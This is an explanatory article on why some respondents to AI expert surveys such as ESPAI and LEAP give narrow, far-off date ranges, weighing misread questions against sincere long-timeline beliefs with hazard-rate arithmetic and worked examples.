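# Narrow, far-off date ranges in AI expert surveys, and whether they come from misreading the question

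## What the surveys ask, and how to recognise a tight, distant answer

Research groups have surveyed AI experts since at least 2009 about when machines will reach particular milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a shop assistant or doing every job that people now do. Some surveys ask each expert for several dates, because a single date does not show how sure the expert is. These are often the dates by which the expert thinks the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached.

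Some respondents may give three dates that are all far away and close together, for instance 95, 100 and 105 years from now. Taken at face value, this answer means the respondent expects a very long wait and is confident about almost exactly when it will end. The respondent may have misread the question, stated a sincere belief, or made an overconfident or improvised guess. The explanation matters because survey teams combine individual answers into one published forecast.

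### Dates with probabilities attached

Suppose a town is building a bridge, and someone asks the engineer when it will open. She gives a 10% chance that it opens within 2 years, a 50% chance within 3 years and a 90% chance within 6. These probabilities are cumulative, so the 50% includes the 10%. Her answer therefore implies an 80% chance that the bridge opens between 2 and 6 years from now, and a 10% chance that it is still closed after 6.

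Her three answers form a date triple, written t10, t50 and t90. Her median is t50, meaning she thinks the opening is equally likely to come before or after it. The gap between t10 and t90 shows how precisely she thinks she knows the date.

### ESPAI and LEAP

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) collects triples of this kind. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the survey, and its *FAQ* lists the researcher Katja Grace as leading it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that this was about 15% of the people contacted. Most questions went to only a random subset of respondents, so individual results are based on fewer answers.

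The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from academia, industry and policy, who explain their forecasts in writing and can win prizes for accuracy. LEAP typically asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, a narrower range than the 10th to 90th. Many of its questions also fix the year and ask for a quantity instead of a date, such as the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030.

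In the spring of 2026, LEAP did ask for the year in which most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals across non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median dates are 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%.

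### Two framings of one question

ESPAI asks about timing in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the question supplies the probabilities and the respondent supplies the number of years until the milestone has a "small chance (10%)", an "even chance (50%)" and a "high chance (90%)". This produces a date triple directly. In the fixed-years framing, the question supplies the years and the respondent supplies the probabilities: how likely is the milestone within 10 years, within 20, and within 50? (For one milestone the last figure is 40, a discrepancy that Grace and colleagues trace to a mistake in an earlier edition and kept for consistency.)

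Respondents were randomly split in half between the two framings, and each person kept the same framing throughout to reduce confusion. Nobody answered both versions, so a respondent's dates cannot be checked against that person's own probabilities.

### Two milestones that sound alike

Two ESPAI milestones describe machines that can outperform human workers at everything. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines, with no human help, can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people.

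Both definitions include instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents in the FAOL group first estimate when four named occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) will be automated, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated and estimate when that will happen.

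The 2023 aggregate forecast, the single curve made from all respondents' answers, reaches 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL, even though, as Grace and colleagues point out, a world with HLMI would seem to have FAOL already or be close to it. A median a century away is therefore an ordinary answer to the FAOL question, so distance alone doesn't make a response suspect.

### Measuring distance and tightness

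Distance can be measured by t50, the even-odds date, or more strictly by t10, the 10% date. A respondent with a t50 of 100 years may still see a real chance within 15 years, whereas one with a t10 of 50 years sees at most a 10% chance of anything sooner. The t10 test fits better here because the puzzle concerns people who expect nothing for decades. A triple therefore counts as distant if its t10 is at or beyond a stated threshold, since its t50 and t90 must be later still.

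Tightness is the ratio t90/t10. The difference between the two dates would be a poor measure. For example, answers of 2, 5 and 12 years and answers of 95, 100 and 105 years both span ten years, but the late date is six times as far away as the early one in the first set and only 1.1 times as far in the second. A ten-year range is unremarkable for an event perhaps a decade away, but it is a very strong claim about an event a century away.

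The ratio has to use years counted from the survey, because the uncertainty begins when the respondent answers. Calendar dates make every answer look tight, since the two thousand years before the survey far exceed the differences after it. In a 2023 survey, an answer of 95, 100 and 105 years corresponds to 2118, 2123 and 2128, and 2128 divided by 2118 is 1.005. That answer is tight, but a wide answer of 5, 20 and 50 years corresponds to 2028, 2043 and 2073, which still gives a ratio of only 1.02.

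Answers of "never" need separate handling. Grace and colleagues recorded them as 100,000,000 years, so a respondent who wrote "never" three times would have a ratio of exactly 1 and would look like the tightest and most distant forecaster in the data, despite having declined to give a date. Such entries can also greatly increase the mean. In the tables that *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compiled from the raw 2023 responses, the mean 10% date for FAOL is about 508,000 years. Two "never" entries among some 390 answers would be enough to produce that figure.

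### A benchmark: the same chance every year

We can judge how small a ratio of 1.1 is by comparing it with the ratio for a respondent who thinks the milestone, if it has not already arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. This yearly chance is called the hazard, and here it is constant, like the chance of a six on a die rolled once a year.

If the hazard is h, the probability that nothing has happened after t years is e^(−ht). Setting this to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives the three dates:

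- t10 = 0.105/h
- t50 = 0.693/h
- t90 = 2.303/h

The hazard cancels when you divide one date by another, so t10 = 0.15 × t50, t90 = 3.3 × t50, and t90/t10 is about 22 whether the milestone is likely soon or in a thousand years. With a median of 100 years, the hazard is about 0.7% a year and the three dates are roughly 15, 100 and 332 years away.

Some published figures come close to this pattern. ESPAI's 2023 aggregate forecast for FAOL reaches 10% after about 14 years and 50% after about 93, and 14 is 0.15 times 93, as it would be under a constant hazard. The HLMI forecast reaches 10% after 4 years and 50% after 24, while a constant hazard would reach 10% after 3.6 years. The match fails above the median. When Adamczewski recomputed the HLMI curve by the original method, it reached 80% in 2110, about 87 years out, while a constant hazard would reach 80% after 56 years.

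LEAP's median dates for artificial general intelligence are about 13, 24 and 39 years after the survey, on the condition that it arrives before 2100. On the same condition, a constant hazard that gives an 80% chance of arrival by 2100 would produce dates of about 10, 23 and 42 years. All these survey figures describe groups, however, and a group whose members each give a narrow range can still produce a wide curve if the members disagree.

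The constant hazard may not be the correct answer. Research accumulates, so a forecaster may reasonably think the yearly chance will be higher in 2060 than it is today, and a rising hazard pulls the ratio below 22. If a milestone needed five equal steps, one after another, each with its own constant hazard, the ratio would fall to about 3.3. Reaching 1.1 this way would take around 650 steps. For some events, a tight, distant date is right. Astronomers can say, for example, that Halley's comet will return in 2061. The benchmark shows how much extra knowledge a narrow range implies, but not whether the respondent has it.

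### Working through 95, 100, 105

The respondent gives a 10% chance of the milestone within 95 years, so the probability that it has not happened falls from 1 to 0.9 over that time. The average hazard is −ln(0.9)/95, or about 0.1% a year.

Over the next ten years the same probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the average hazard is ln(9)/10, or about 22% a year. (This is a continuous rate, equivalent to roughly a 20% chance in any single year.) The hazard has risen some 200-fold. Within the decade it rises further, from about 12% a year before year 100 to about 32% after it.

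These are averages, and three dates don't show how the respondent would spread the first 10% over 95 years. If most of that 10% falls in the last few years, the hazard before then is even lower and the jump is larger.

Someone with the same median as this respondent but a constant hazard would put the chance within the next 50 years at 29%. This respondent has committed to 10% at most. A survey report that published only medians would show the two as agreeing.

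The size of the jump depends only on the ratio t90/t10. For any triple, the average hazard between t10 and t90 divided by the average hazard before t10 equals 20.9/(t90/t10 − 1). A ratio of 22 gives no jump, a ratio of 2 gives a 21-fold jump, and a ratio of 1.1 gives a jump of about 200-fold. The ratio therefore shows how suddenly the milestone's prospects change, which is another reason to prefer it to the plain difference.

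### Other triples, and where to draw the line

A working rule might call a triple distant if t10 is at least 50 years, and tight if t90/t10 is at most 1.5. Applied to six triples, it gives these results:

| t10, t50, t90 (years) | t90/t10 | Jump in hazard | Under the working rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 100, 105 | 1.1 | about 200-fold | tight and distant |
| 8, 9, 10 | 1.25 | 83-fold | tight and near |
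| 60, 80, 100 | 1.7 | 31-fold | distant, narrowly misses tight |
| 40, 70, 100 | 2.5 | 14-fold | neither, though t50 is past 50 |
| 5, 20, 50 | 10 | 2.3-fold | wide and near |
| 60, 200, 1000 | 17 | 1.3-fold | distant and wide |

The respondent who answered 8, 9, 10 is nearly as precise as the one who answered 95, 100, 105, but about something a person might plausibly see coming. The one who answered 60, 200, 1000 also expects nothing for decades, but openly admits not knowing when the wait will end. Neither answer is puzzling in the way that the first row is.

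Both cut-offs are choices, and modest adjustments change how real answers are classified. If the tightness limit is raised from 1.5 to 2, the triple 60, 80, 100 counts as tight and distant. The answer 100, 150, 200 has a ratio of exactly 2, so its classification then depends on whether the limit is "at most 2" or "below 2".

A looser rule fails more seriously. In the table, 40, 70 and 100 are the median 10%, 50% and 90% dates for FAOL in the 2023 raw data, and 5, 20 and 50 are those for HLMI, both from Adamczewski. (Each figure is the median of its own column, so any one respondent may not have given either set.) An analyst who measured distance by t50 and allowed ratios up to 2.5 would class the middle of the FAOL answers as anomalous. Any count of tight, distant respondents should therefore state both thresholds, and preferably show how the count changes when they change.

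### What the fixed-years framing hides

This test cannot be applied to the half of ESPAI's timing answers that use the fixed-years framing. A respondent in that framing might give FAOL a 0% chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. The answer is distant, since t10 must lie beyond 50 years, but t90 cannot be worked out from it. The same three zeros would come from someone who believes 95, 100, 105, from someone who believes 60, 200, 1000 and treats the small early chance as nil, and from someone who thinks full automation will never be possible.

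Answers like this are common. In Adamczewski's tables, the 15th percentile response for FAOL is 0% at 10, 20 and 50 years. At least 15% of respondents therefore gave it no chance within 50 years, and if their answers were consistent, they gave it none within 10 or 20 years either. The median responses were 0%, 2% and 10%, so for at least half the respondents, FAOL doesn't reach a 10% chance until 50 years or later.

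The framing can show that an answer is tight only when the probability rises from 10% to 90% inside the window. Someone who answers 0%, 5% and 95% has a t10 after year 20 and a t90 before year 50, so the ratio of t90 to t10 is below 2.5. But that t10 is also under 50 years, so the answer is not distant under the working rule. A curve fitted to three low probabilities will still produce a t90, but that number reflects the curve shape the analyst chose.

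### How many respondents answer this way

No one appears to have published a count of respondents who gave tight, distant answers in either survey. Grace and colleagues report the aggregate curves, a random selection of individual curves and the number of answers they excluded as invalid. Adamczewski reports the spread between respondents separately for each column, so readers can't match a respondent's 10% date with their 90% date. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues leave the gaps between each forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles to future work.

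The column figures do limit how common tight, distant answers can be. For HLMI, the 85th percentile of the 10% dates is 20 years, so no more than about 15% of respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing can have given a 10% date of 50 years or more, and tight answers that distant can be no more common than that. For FAOL the ceiling is much higher. The median 10% date is 40 years, which allows up to half the respondents to be distant at the 50-year threshold, and at least 15% gave a 10% date of 100 years or more. The ESPAI team has made the anonymised responses public, so anyone could work out how many of these respondents also gave a 90% date soon after their 10% date.

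## The case that these answers come from misreading the question

A respondent who answers 95, 100 and 105 years and means it must think that the yearly chance of reaching the milestone will stay near a tenth of a percent for most of a century and then rise about 200-fold. It is hard to imagine what anyone could know today that would put the jump at year 95 rather than year 60 or year 150. Typing the wrong kind of number into a box takes only a moment's inattention, so a mistake seems more likely than a sincere forecast.

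ESPAI respondents had many chances to make mistakes. Grace and colleagues estimated that the 2023 survey took a median of 16 minutes. In that time, the average respondent was asked for three numbers on each of six or seven milestones, along with questions on other subjects. About 200 of some 2,750 respondents, all published AI researchers, gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the time allowed grew longer, which is logically impossible.

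The ESPAI team has also taken strange answers as a sign of misunderstanding before. One question asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of some input, such as funding or researcher effort. In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues report getting far more answers of exactly 0% or 100% than they expected, and suggest that some people misunderstood the question. The same reasoning would apply to a respondent who is nearly certain about one decade in the 2120s.

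But the argument depends on which misreadings lead to dates that are both far away and close together, as well as on how common slips are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 respondent in 1,000 sincerely believes in a narrow, far-off range and 1 in 50 makes a slip. If every slip produced such a range, slips would outnumber sincere beliefs among these answers by 20 to 1. If only 1 slip in 100 did, sincere beliefs would outnumber slips by 5 to 1.

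### A calendar year instead of a number of years

In the fixed-probabilities framing, ESPAI asks for a number of years, but some respondents enter a calendar year. Someone in 2023 who expects HLMI around the middle of the century might enter 2040, 2050 and 2060. Read literally, those are waits of 2,040 to 2,060 years, which would put HLMI between 4063 and 4083. The ratio t90/t10 is about 1.01, so the range looks even narrower than an answer of 95, 100 and 105 years. The respondent meant 17, 27 and 37 years, which gives an unremarkable ratio of 2.2.

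Respondents who enter calendar years by mistake appear to give a narrow range even if they are very unsure, because calendar years make any range look narrow. The last of their three years would have to be after 3000 for its ratio to the first to exceed the working limit of 1.5.

A calendar year entered in place of a number of years is also easy to spot, because hardly anyone who understood the question would answer "2,040 years". Grace and colleagues give the example of someone typing 2033 instead of 10, and they convert such entries to numbers of years before analysis.

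People often drop the century from a date, so a respondent who mistakenly gave calendar years might type 60, 70 and 80 for 2060, 2070 and 2080. Read as waits in years, these answers have a ratio of 1.33 and count as tight and distant under the working rule, while the intended waits of 37, 47 and 57 years are neither. This is a conjecture, since Grace and colleagues describe only four-digit years. But two-digit years would be much harder to spot, and nobody could detect the mistake from the answer alone, because 60, 70 and 80 are also ordinary numbers of years.

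### Percentages read as shares of the work

A respondent may read 10%, 50% and 90% as shares of human work, and give the dates by which machines will do that much of it. ESPAI labels the percentages as chances, which should discourage this reading. Respondents may still misread the FAOL question this way, because "full automation" sounds like the end of a gradual process and they have just considered several occupations one at a time.

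People who read the question this way usually give an early first date. Murphy and colleagues estimate that generative AI assisted with about 4% of US work hours in late 2024, and their median expert expects 18% in 2030. Assisting with work is less than automating it, but someone with this reading could easily place the first tenth within a few years and the last tenth a century away. If they answered 5, 30 and 100 years, the last date would be 20 times the first, close to the ratio of 22 that a constant hazard gives, and the answer would look like a careful forecast.

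To give three far-off dates close together under this reading, a respondent would have to expect almost no automation for decades and then nearly all of it within a few years. Machines already do some of the work, so a distant date for automating the first tenth is hard to defend.

### Adoption instead of feasibility

A machine may be able to do a surgeon's job long before hospitals use one. The ESPAI questions are about when such a machine could exist, so a respondent who answers about when it will be used will give later dates. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues write that, from their experience testing the questions, respondents might misread the FAOL question this way. They list this among several explanations for the long gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. The version published in 2025 leaves the suggestion out.

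Adding a fixed delay to all three dates keeps the gaps between them the same but reduces the ratio of the latest to the earliest. Suppose a respondent thinks full automation will become feasible after 17, 27 and 37 years, and that society will take another 40 years to adopt it. If they include that delay in their answer, they give 57, 67 and 77 years. The ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.35, so the range looks narrow and distant even though the respondent has no strange belief about the technology. Reducing the ratio to 1.1 would take a delay of about 183 years.

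The calculation assumes the respondent is sure about the delay. Someone who thinks adoption could take anywhere from ten years to a hundred should give a much wider range.

The 2023 data partly fit this explanation. In the raw responses, the median 10%, 50% and 90% dates for FAOL are 35, 50 and 50 years later than those for HLMI, and the ratio drops from 10 to 2.5, roughly as it would if people had added a delay of several decades. The aggregate curves, which also include the fixed-years answers, don't fit a single fixed delay, because FAOL trails HLMI by 10 years at the 10% point and by 69 years at the 50% point.

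Neither comparison shows that anyone misread the question. A respondent who thinks the last few occupations will take decades longer to automate would give the same dates. If a respondent took the question to be about adoption, their other answers might show it, for example a surprisingly late date for truck drivers.

### A missed condition

Some questions ask for dates under an assumption, which for HLMI is that science continues without major disruption. Anyone who overlooks this will also allow for wars and economic collapse, which widens the range, mostly by making the 90% date later. If a respondent sees a one-in-ten chance that disaster ends AI research for good, the overall chance of HLMI can never pass 90%, while the 10% date barely moves.

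LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a more complicated condition. In its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen, if it does. Besides limiting cost, the definition of AGI requires the system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation.

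A footnote in the institute's announcement summarises the milestone as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so someone who read only the footnote would picture a harder milestone.

Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) answered much as the experts did. Their median probability was also 80%, and their median year was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. The announcement doesn't report 10% or 90% dates or mention any odd or excluded answers, so we can't tell from the published medians whether some panelists gave three dates just before 2100.

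#### Whether the condition pushes dates towards 2100

A doubter who has to assume that AGI arrives before 2100 might seem bound to answer "just before 2100, then". A constant hazard gives a different result. Let W be the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. With a hazard of h, the probability of arrival within t years, given arrival within W years, is

(1 − e^(−ht)) / (1 − e^(−hW)).

When h is small, this is very close to t/W, so every year in the period is about equally likely. The 10%, 50% and 90% dates then fall after 7, 37 and 67 years, in roughly 2033, 2063 and 2093. The wait until the 90% date is about 9 times the wait until the 10% date. A sceptic who reads the question correctly and has no view about when the yearly chance will rise should therefore spread the dates across the whole period.

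A hazard that rises over time can bring the dates close together. Suppose AGI needs six successive steps, each with the same low constant hazard, so that all six are very unlikely to be finished by 2100. If they are finished by then, the probability that AGI arrives within t years is about (t/W)^6, where W is the number of years until 2100. The 10%, 50% and 90% dates are then roughly 2076, 2092 and 2099. The 10% date is 50 years away, and the 90% date is only about 1.4 times as far off, so a respondent could give a narrow, distant range without misreading the question. That respondent should also have given a very low probability of AGI before 2100, which an analyst could check.

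Without a condition, a ratio this low would require far more steps. The condition lowers the ratio by excluding arrivals after 2100, which removes the long upper end of the range.

#### What happens when someone misses it

A respondent might assume a constant hazard that implies a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. If they answer on the condition that AGI arrives by 2100, as the question asks, their 25%, 50% and 75% dates should be about 2043, 2061 and 2080. If they ignore that condition, the dates become 2121, 2256 and 2486.

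Those dates are distant but far apart, and they reveal the mistake because none of them falls before 2100. A form that didn't accept years after 2100 would hide the mistake. The respondent might then enter 2100, or a year close to it, in all three boxes, which would produce a narrow, distant range.

The question also asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which may be some years after it arrives. Someone who overlooks that part will give dates that are slightly too early. An earlier LEAP question about panelists' future opinions caused more serious confusion.

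### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. It then asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. In the white paper released on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as the probabilities experts gave to each scenario being the best match.

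Four days later, Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question on the Effective Altruism Forum in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Bouchard first objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that could load a dishwasher. On 20 November Bouchard added that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If a forecast gives Joe Biden 55% of the national vote, his chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but it is certainly not 55%.

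Another forum writer, titotal, then separated three questions:

- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

LEAP had asked for the percentage of the panel that would choose rapid progress. A footnote in the white paper described the result as a probability about the panel's choice, but the main text presented it as the probability of rapid progress.

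Even someone who reasons perfectly would give different probabilities for rapid progress and for a panel choosing "rapid". In titotal's example, a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid", and if it doesn't, the panel still has a 20% chance of doing so. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

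If the question asks what percentage of the panel will choose "rapid", suppose the forecaster expects about 86% to choose it if progress is rapid and about 20% otherwise. The probability-weighted average is 35%. According to titotal, LEAP scores this question by squared error, which makes 35% the best answer. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%. The same forecaster could therefore correctly write 20%, 23%, 35% or 36%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

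Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied in the forum discussion. He defended asking about the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas the institute can count the panel's votes and use them to score and reward forecasts. He also defended presenting the results as probabilities, but agreed to add the words "best matching" and explain the method more clearly. Ezra Karger, another author, told titotal that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, and that the criticism did not greatly affect them. titotal accepted that the problem with this question did not invalidate the other results.

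By 2 December the institute had corrected the report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

#### Whether respondents misread it too

The authors' mistake doesn't prove that respondents made the same one, but titotal thinks many did. The question and its scenarios fill three and a half pages, and nothing at the end reminds respondents what to estimate. David Mathers, one of LEAP's forecasters, described the percentage as the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. He later called his error decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. titotal takes this as an admission that Mathers answered the wrong question, but Mathers said only that he had mischaracterised it.

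People also read the scenarios very differently. Bouchard thought the slow scenario described something close to AGI, while Murphy reported that some people believed AI had already reached that level. LEAP had a similar problem with a question about students' use of AI, which titotal notes the institute excluded because of "substantial misinterpretation".

The episode makes it more plausible that experts misread timing questions. It involves the same confusion between a share and a probability as the automation example, but in the opposite direction. The answers didn't look wrong, since 23% is a believable response to all three of titotal's questions. Bouchard found the problem by reading the wording. If misreadings often produce ordinary numbers like this, removing strange answers will leave most misreadings in the data.

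### The same belief under different readings

The table shows how one respondent in 2023, who thinks a milestone will become feasible after 17, 27 and 37 years, would answer under each misreading. The share reading assumes that machines do a tenth of the work after 3 years, half after 15 and nine tenths after 30. The missed-condition reading assumes a 10% chance that disaster ends AI research before the milestone is near.

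| What the respondent answers | t10, t50, t90 as recorded | t90/t10 | Under the working rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question as asked | 17, 27, 37 | 2.2 | neither |
| Calendar year, four digits | 2040, 2050, 2060 | 1.01 | tight and distant |
| Calendar year, two digits | 40, 50, 60 | 1.5 | tight, not distant |
| Share of work automated | 3, 15, 30 | 10 | wide and near |
| Adoption, 40 years later | 57, 67, 77 | 1.35 | tight and distant |
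| Date without the no-disruption condition | about 17, about 28, never | no finite ratio | wide and near |

Respondents who enter four-digit calendar years instead of a number of years from now almost always give three answers that are close together and far off. Those who enter two-digit years can do the same if the dates are late enough, as when they write 60, 70 and 80 for 2060, 2070 and 2080. Respondents who think the question is about adoption can also give such answers if they expect a long delay and are sure how long it will be.

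None of these misreadings explains 95, 100 and 105 well. The numbers are too small to be calendar years written in full. If they were short for 2095, 2100 and 2105, the respondent meant 72, 77 and 82 years, which is still a narrow, distant range. A respondent who thought the question was about adoption could have turned 15, 20 and 25 years into 95, 100 and 105, but only by adding a delay of exactly 80 years to each. That would mean claiming to know how long society will take to adopt a technology that doesn't yet exist, which is almost as puzzling as claiming to know when it will arrive.

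## The case that these answers are sincere beliefs

Some AI researchers think machines able to do every human job are generations away. They think today's systems lack the general competence of an ordinary worker, even when they score well on tests, and that closing that gap will take discoveries nobody has made yet. A survey of expert opinion is meant to record such views, so an analyst who discards a date for being too late replaces the expert's forecast with their own.

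Every edition of ESPAI has produced late dates for FAOL. Grace and colleagues report that the aggregate forecast put a 50% chance of FAOL at 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Random mistakes would be unlikely to produce such late dates three times, but a misreading caused by the question's wording, such as answering about adoption, could. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 aggregate still gave FAOL a 10% chance within 20 years.

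A small panel answered the HLMI question twice, which is a better test of whether people mean what they write than asking them once. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the panel's combined dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI were 2037, 2062 and 2105 in 2016, and 2042, 2076 and 2134 in 2019. The 50% date was 46 years away in 2016 and 57 years away in 2019, so the panel had not simply typed a large number by accident and corrected it later. But these figures combine everyone's answers, so they can't show whether any one person gave a narrow range both times.

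Sincerity does not make a forecast accurate, but distant forecasts can turn out right. In 1972 Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most of them expected human-level machine intelligence to take at least 50 years, which it did. This supports their judgement, but it does not show how precisely any of them could have named the year.

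### Long timelines in print

Many people publicly defend long timelines. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regard talk of imminent AGI as marketing spin, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng says AGI is decades away in QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). Far fewer give a date range with probabilities.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has given one of the latest dates. In 2018, for a book of interviews, Martin Ford asked AI researchers for the year by which AGI would have at least an even chance of existing. Eighteen gave a guess and five refused, according to the text at Packt, the book's publisher. Only Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and Brooks, who said 2200, let Ford print their names beside their guesses.

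In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a 2019 blog post, Brooks explains why he expects such a long wait. He argues that a machine with general intelligence should at least be able to drive a car, which he considers a very low bar. Chris Urmson, who used to lead Google's self-driving project, had said that driverless cars would spread over the next 30 to 50 years, so Brooks concludes that AGI must be further off than that. (A reader objected that Urmson expected small deployments within five years and was describing how long they would take to spread. Feasibility and adoption are easy to confuse even outside a survey.) Brooks also wrote that he wished he had told Ford 2300. He had moved his central estimate by a century within about a year, so he can hardly think the date is known to within a decade.

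Most of Brooks's other forecasts give an earliest date but no latest one. For example, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in July 2026, he still expects no robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. He also expects no robot with a six-year-old's understanding of people before 2050. When he did give both dates, the event was close. In 2018 he predicted that tourist flights to the edge of space would start running more often than weekly between 2022 and 2026. He now says he was too optimistic.

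In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, a former researcher at the research group Epoch AI, gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and about a 30% chance that it happens within ten. With a 20-year median, a constant hazard (the same chance each year if it hasn't happened yet) gives a 29% chance within ten years. So at these two points, Erdil's forecast has the same wide spread as the benchmark, even though the essay was written to defend long timelines.

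Erdil's argument shows where the spread comes from. He estimates how much revenue AI would earn if it did all remote work, then asks when the chip maker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. That would take seven or eight years if Nvidia's revenue keeps growing by the same percentage each year, but centuries if it keeps growing by the same dollar amount, as it had since early 2023. He thinks the truth lies in between, but the growth assumption alone can change the wait more than tenfold.

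His own estimate has also changed. In *AI Timelines*, an earlier discussion with the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil put the median for automating 99% of remote jobs at 40 years, while Cotra said 13 and Kokotajlo said 4. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Careful people can evidently disagree by a factor of ten, so a late date isn't a sign of carelessness.

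The people who publish full ranges mostly expect AGI soon. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts researchers who have published at least two precise forecasts with confidence intervals, and the dates on the chart run only to 2046. According to the post, most famous people in AI make no specific predictions. Published forecasts are therefore a poor guide to how wide a range people who expect a long wait would give if asked.

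Two estimates from 2018 come closest to the puzzling answers. *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated 50 to 70 years until human-level AI, and that Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, estimated 50 to 100. If the ends of these ranges were 10% and 90% dates, Russell's range would have a ratio of 1.4 and count as tight and distant under the working rule. LeCun's would have a ratio of 2, which is not tight. But neither range has probabilities attached. Russell may have meant that the even-odds date is 50 to 70 years away, in which case his 10% date would be much earlier and his 90% date much later.

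### What the 2023 answers can show

For FAOL in the fixed-probabilities framing, Adamczewski gives these summaries of the raw 2023 answers, in years from the survey:

| Chance of FAOL | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 |

As before, the median column need not describe any one respondent. Suppose three people had answered:

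- 10, 70 and 500 years
- 40, 50 and 60 years
- 90, 95 and 100 years

The medians are again 40, 70 and 100, although nobody gave those three numbers, and the third person's range is narrow and far off. The medians would be the same if all three people had answered 40, 70 and 100, but then none of the ranges would be narrow.

The right-hand column has the same problem. At least 15% of respondents put the 90% date 500 or more years away, and their answers would count as tight only if they had also put the 10% date more than 330 years away.

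Adamczewski also looked at the probability of FAOL by particular years on each respondent's fitted curve. For 2080 and 2100, he found a big cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Wide individual ranges would tend to put more of these probabilities in between. For example, a forecast with a constant hazard and a median of 70 years would give a 43% chance by 2080 and 53% by 2100. The clusters suggest that many respondents hold quite definite views and disagree with each other, as they would if experts had divided into camps.

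Two clusters could also have other causes. Half the respondents used the fixed-years framing, where many people typed 0% or 100%. Curve fitting can also exaggerate confidence. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. A split between people thinking about feasibility and people thinking about adoption would have a similar effect. The HLMI answers from the same survey show no such strong division.

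Even if the camps are real, a chance near 0% by 2100 doesn't make an answer's date range narrow, and neither do three answers of 0% in the fixed-years framing.

### "Never" is not a date

Some researchers don't expect AGI at any date. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible and answers two objections. The first is that brains are physical systems and computers can compute whatever physical systems do, so a computer could in principle do anything a brain does. According to the essay, this argument does not establish its conclusion. The second objection is that steadily rising test scores show that general intelligence is getting closer. The essay says recent audits of how researchers run such tests seriously weaken this objection.

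*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) argues from the physical reality of computation instead. OODA Loop's short notice of the post describes Dettmers as a research scientist at Ai2 and mentions energy as one of the physical limits. Someone with either view has thought about the question, but their answer is "never", which no number of years expresses, so ESPAI has to code it as an enormous number.

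An earlier survey offered a better option, a box marked "never". In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. For each, respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick the box. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a repost of a 2016 paper, reports that 2 people ticked it for the 10% date, 7 for the 50% date and 28, or 16.5% of respondents, for the 90% date.

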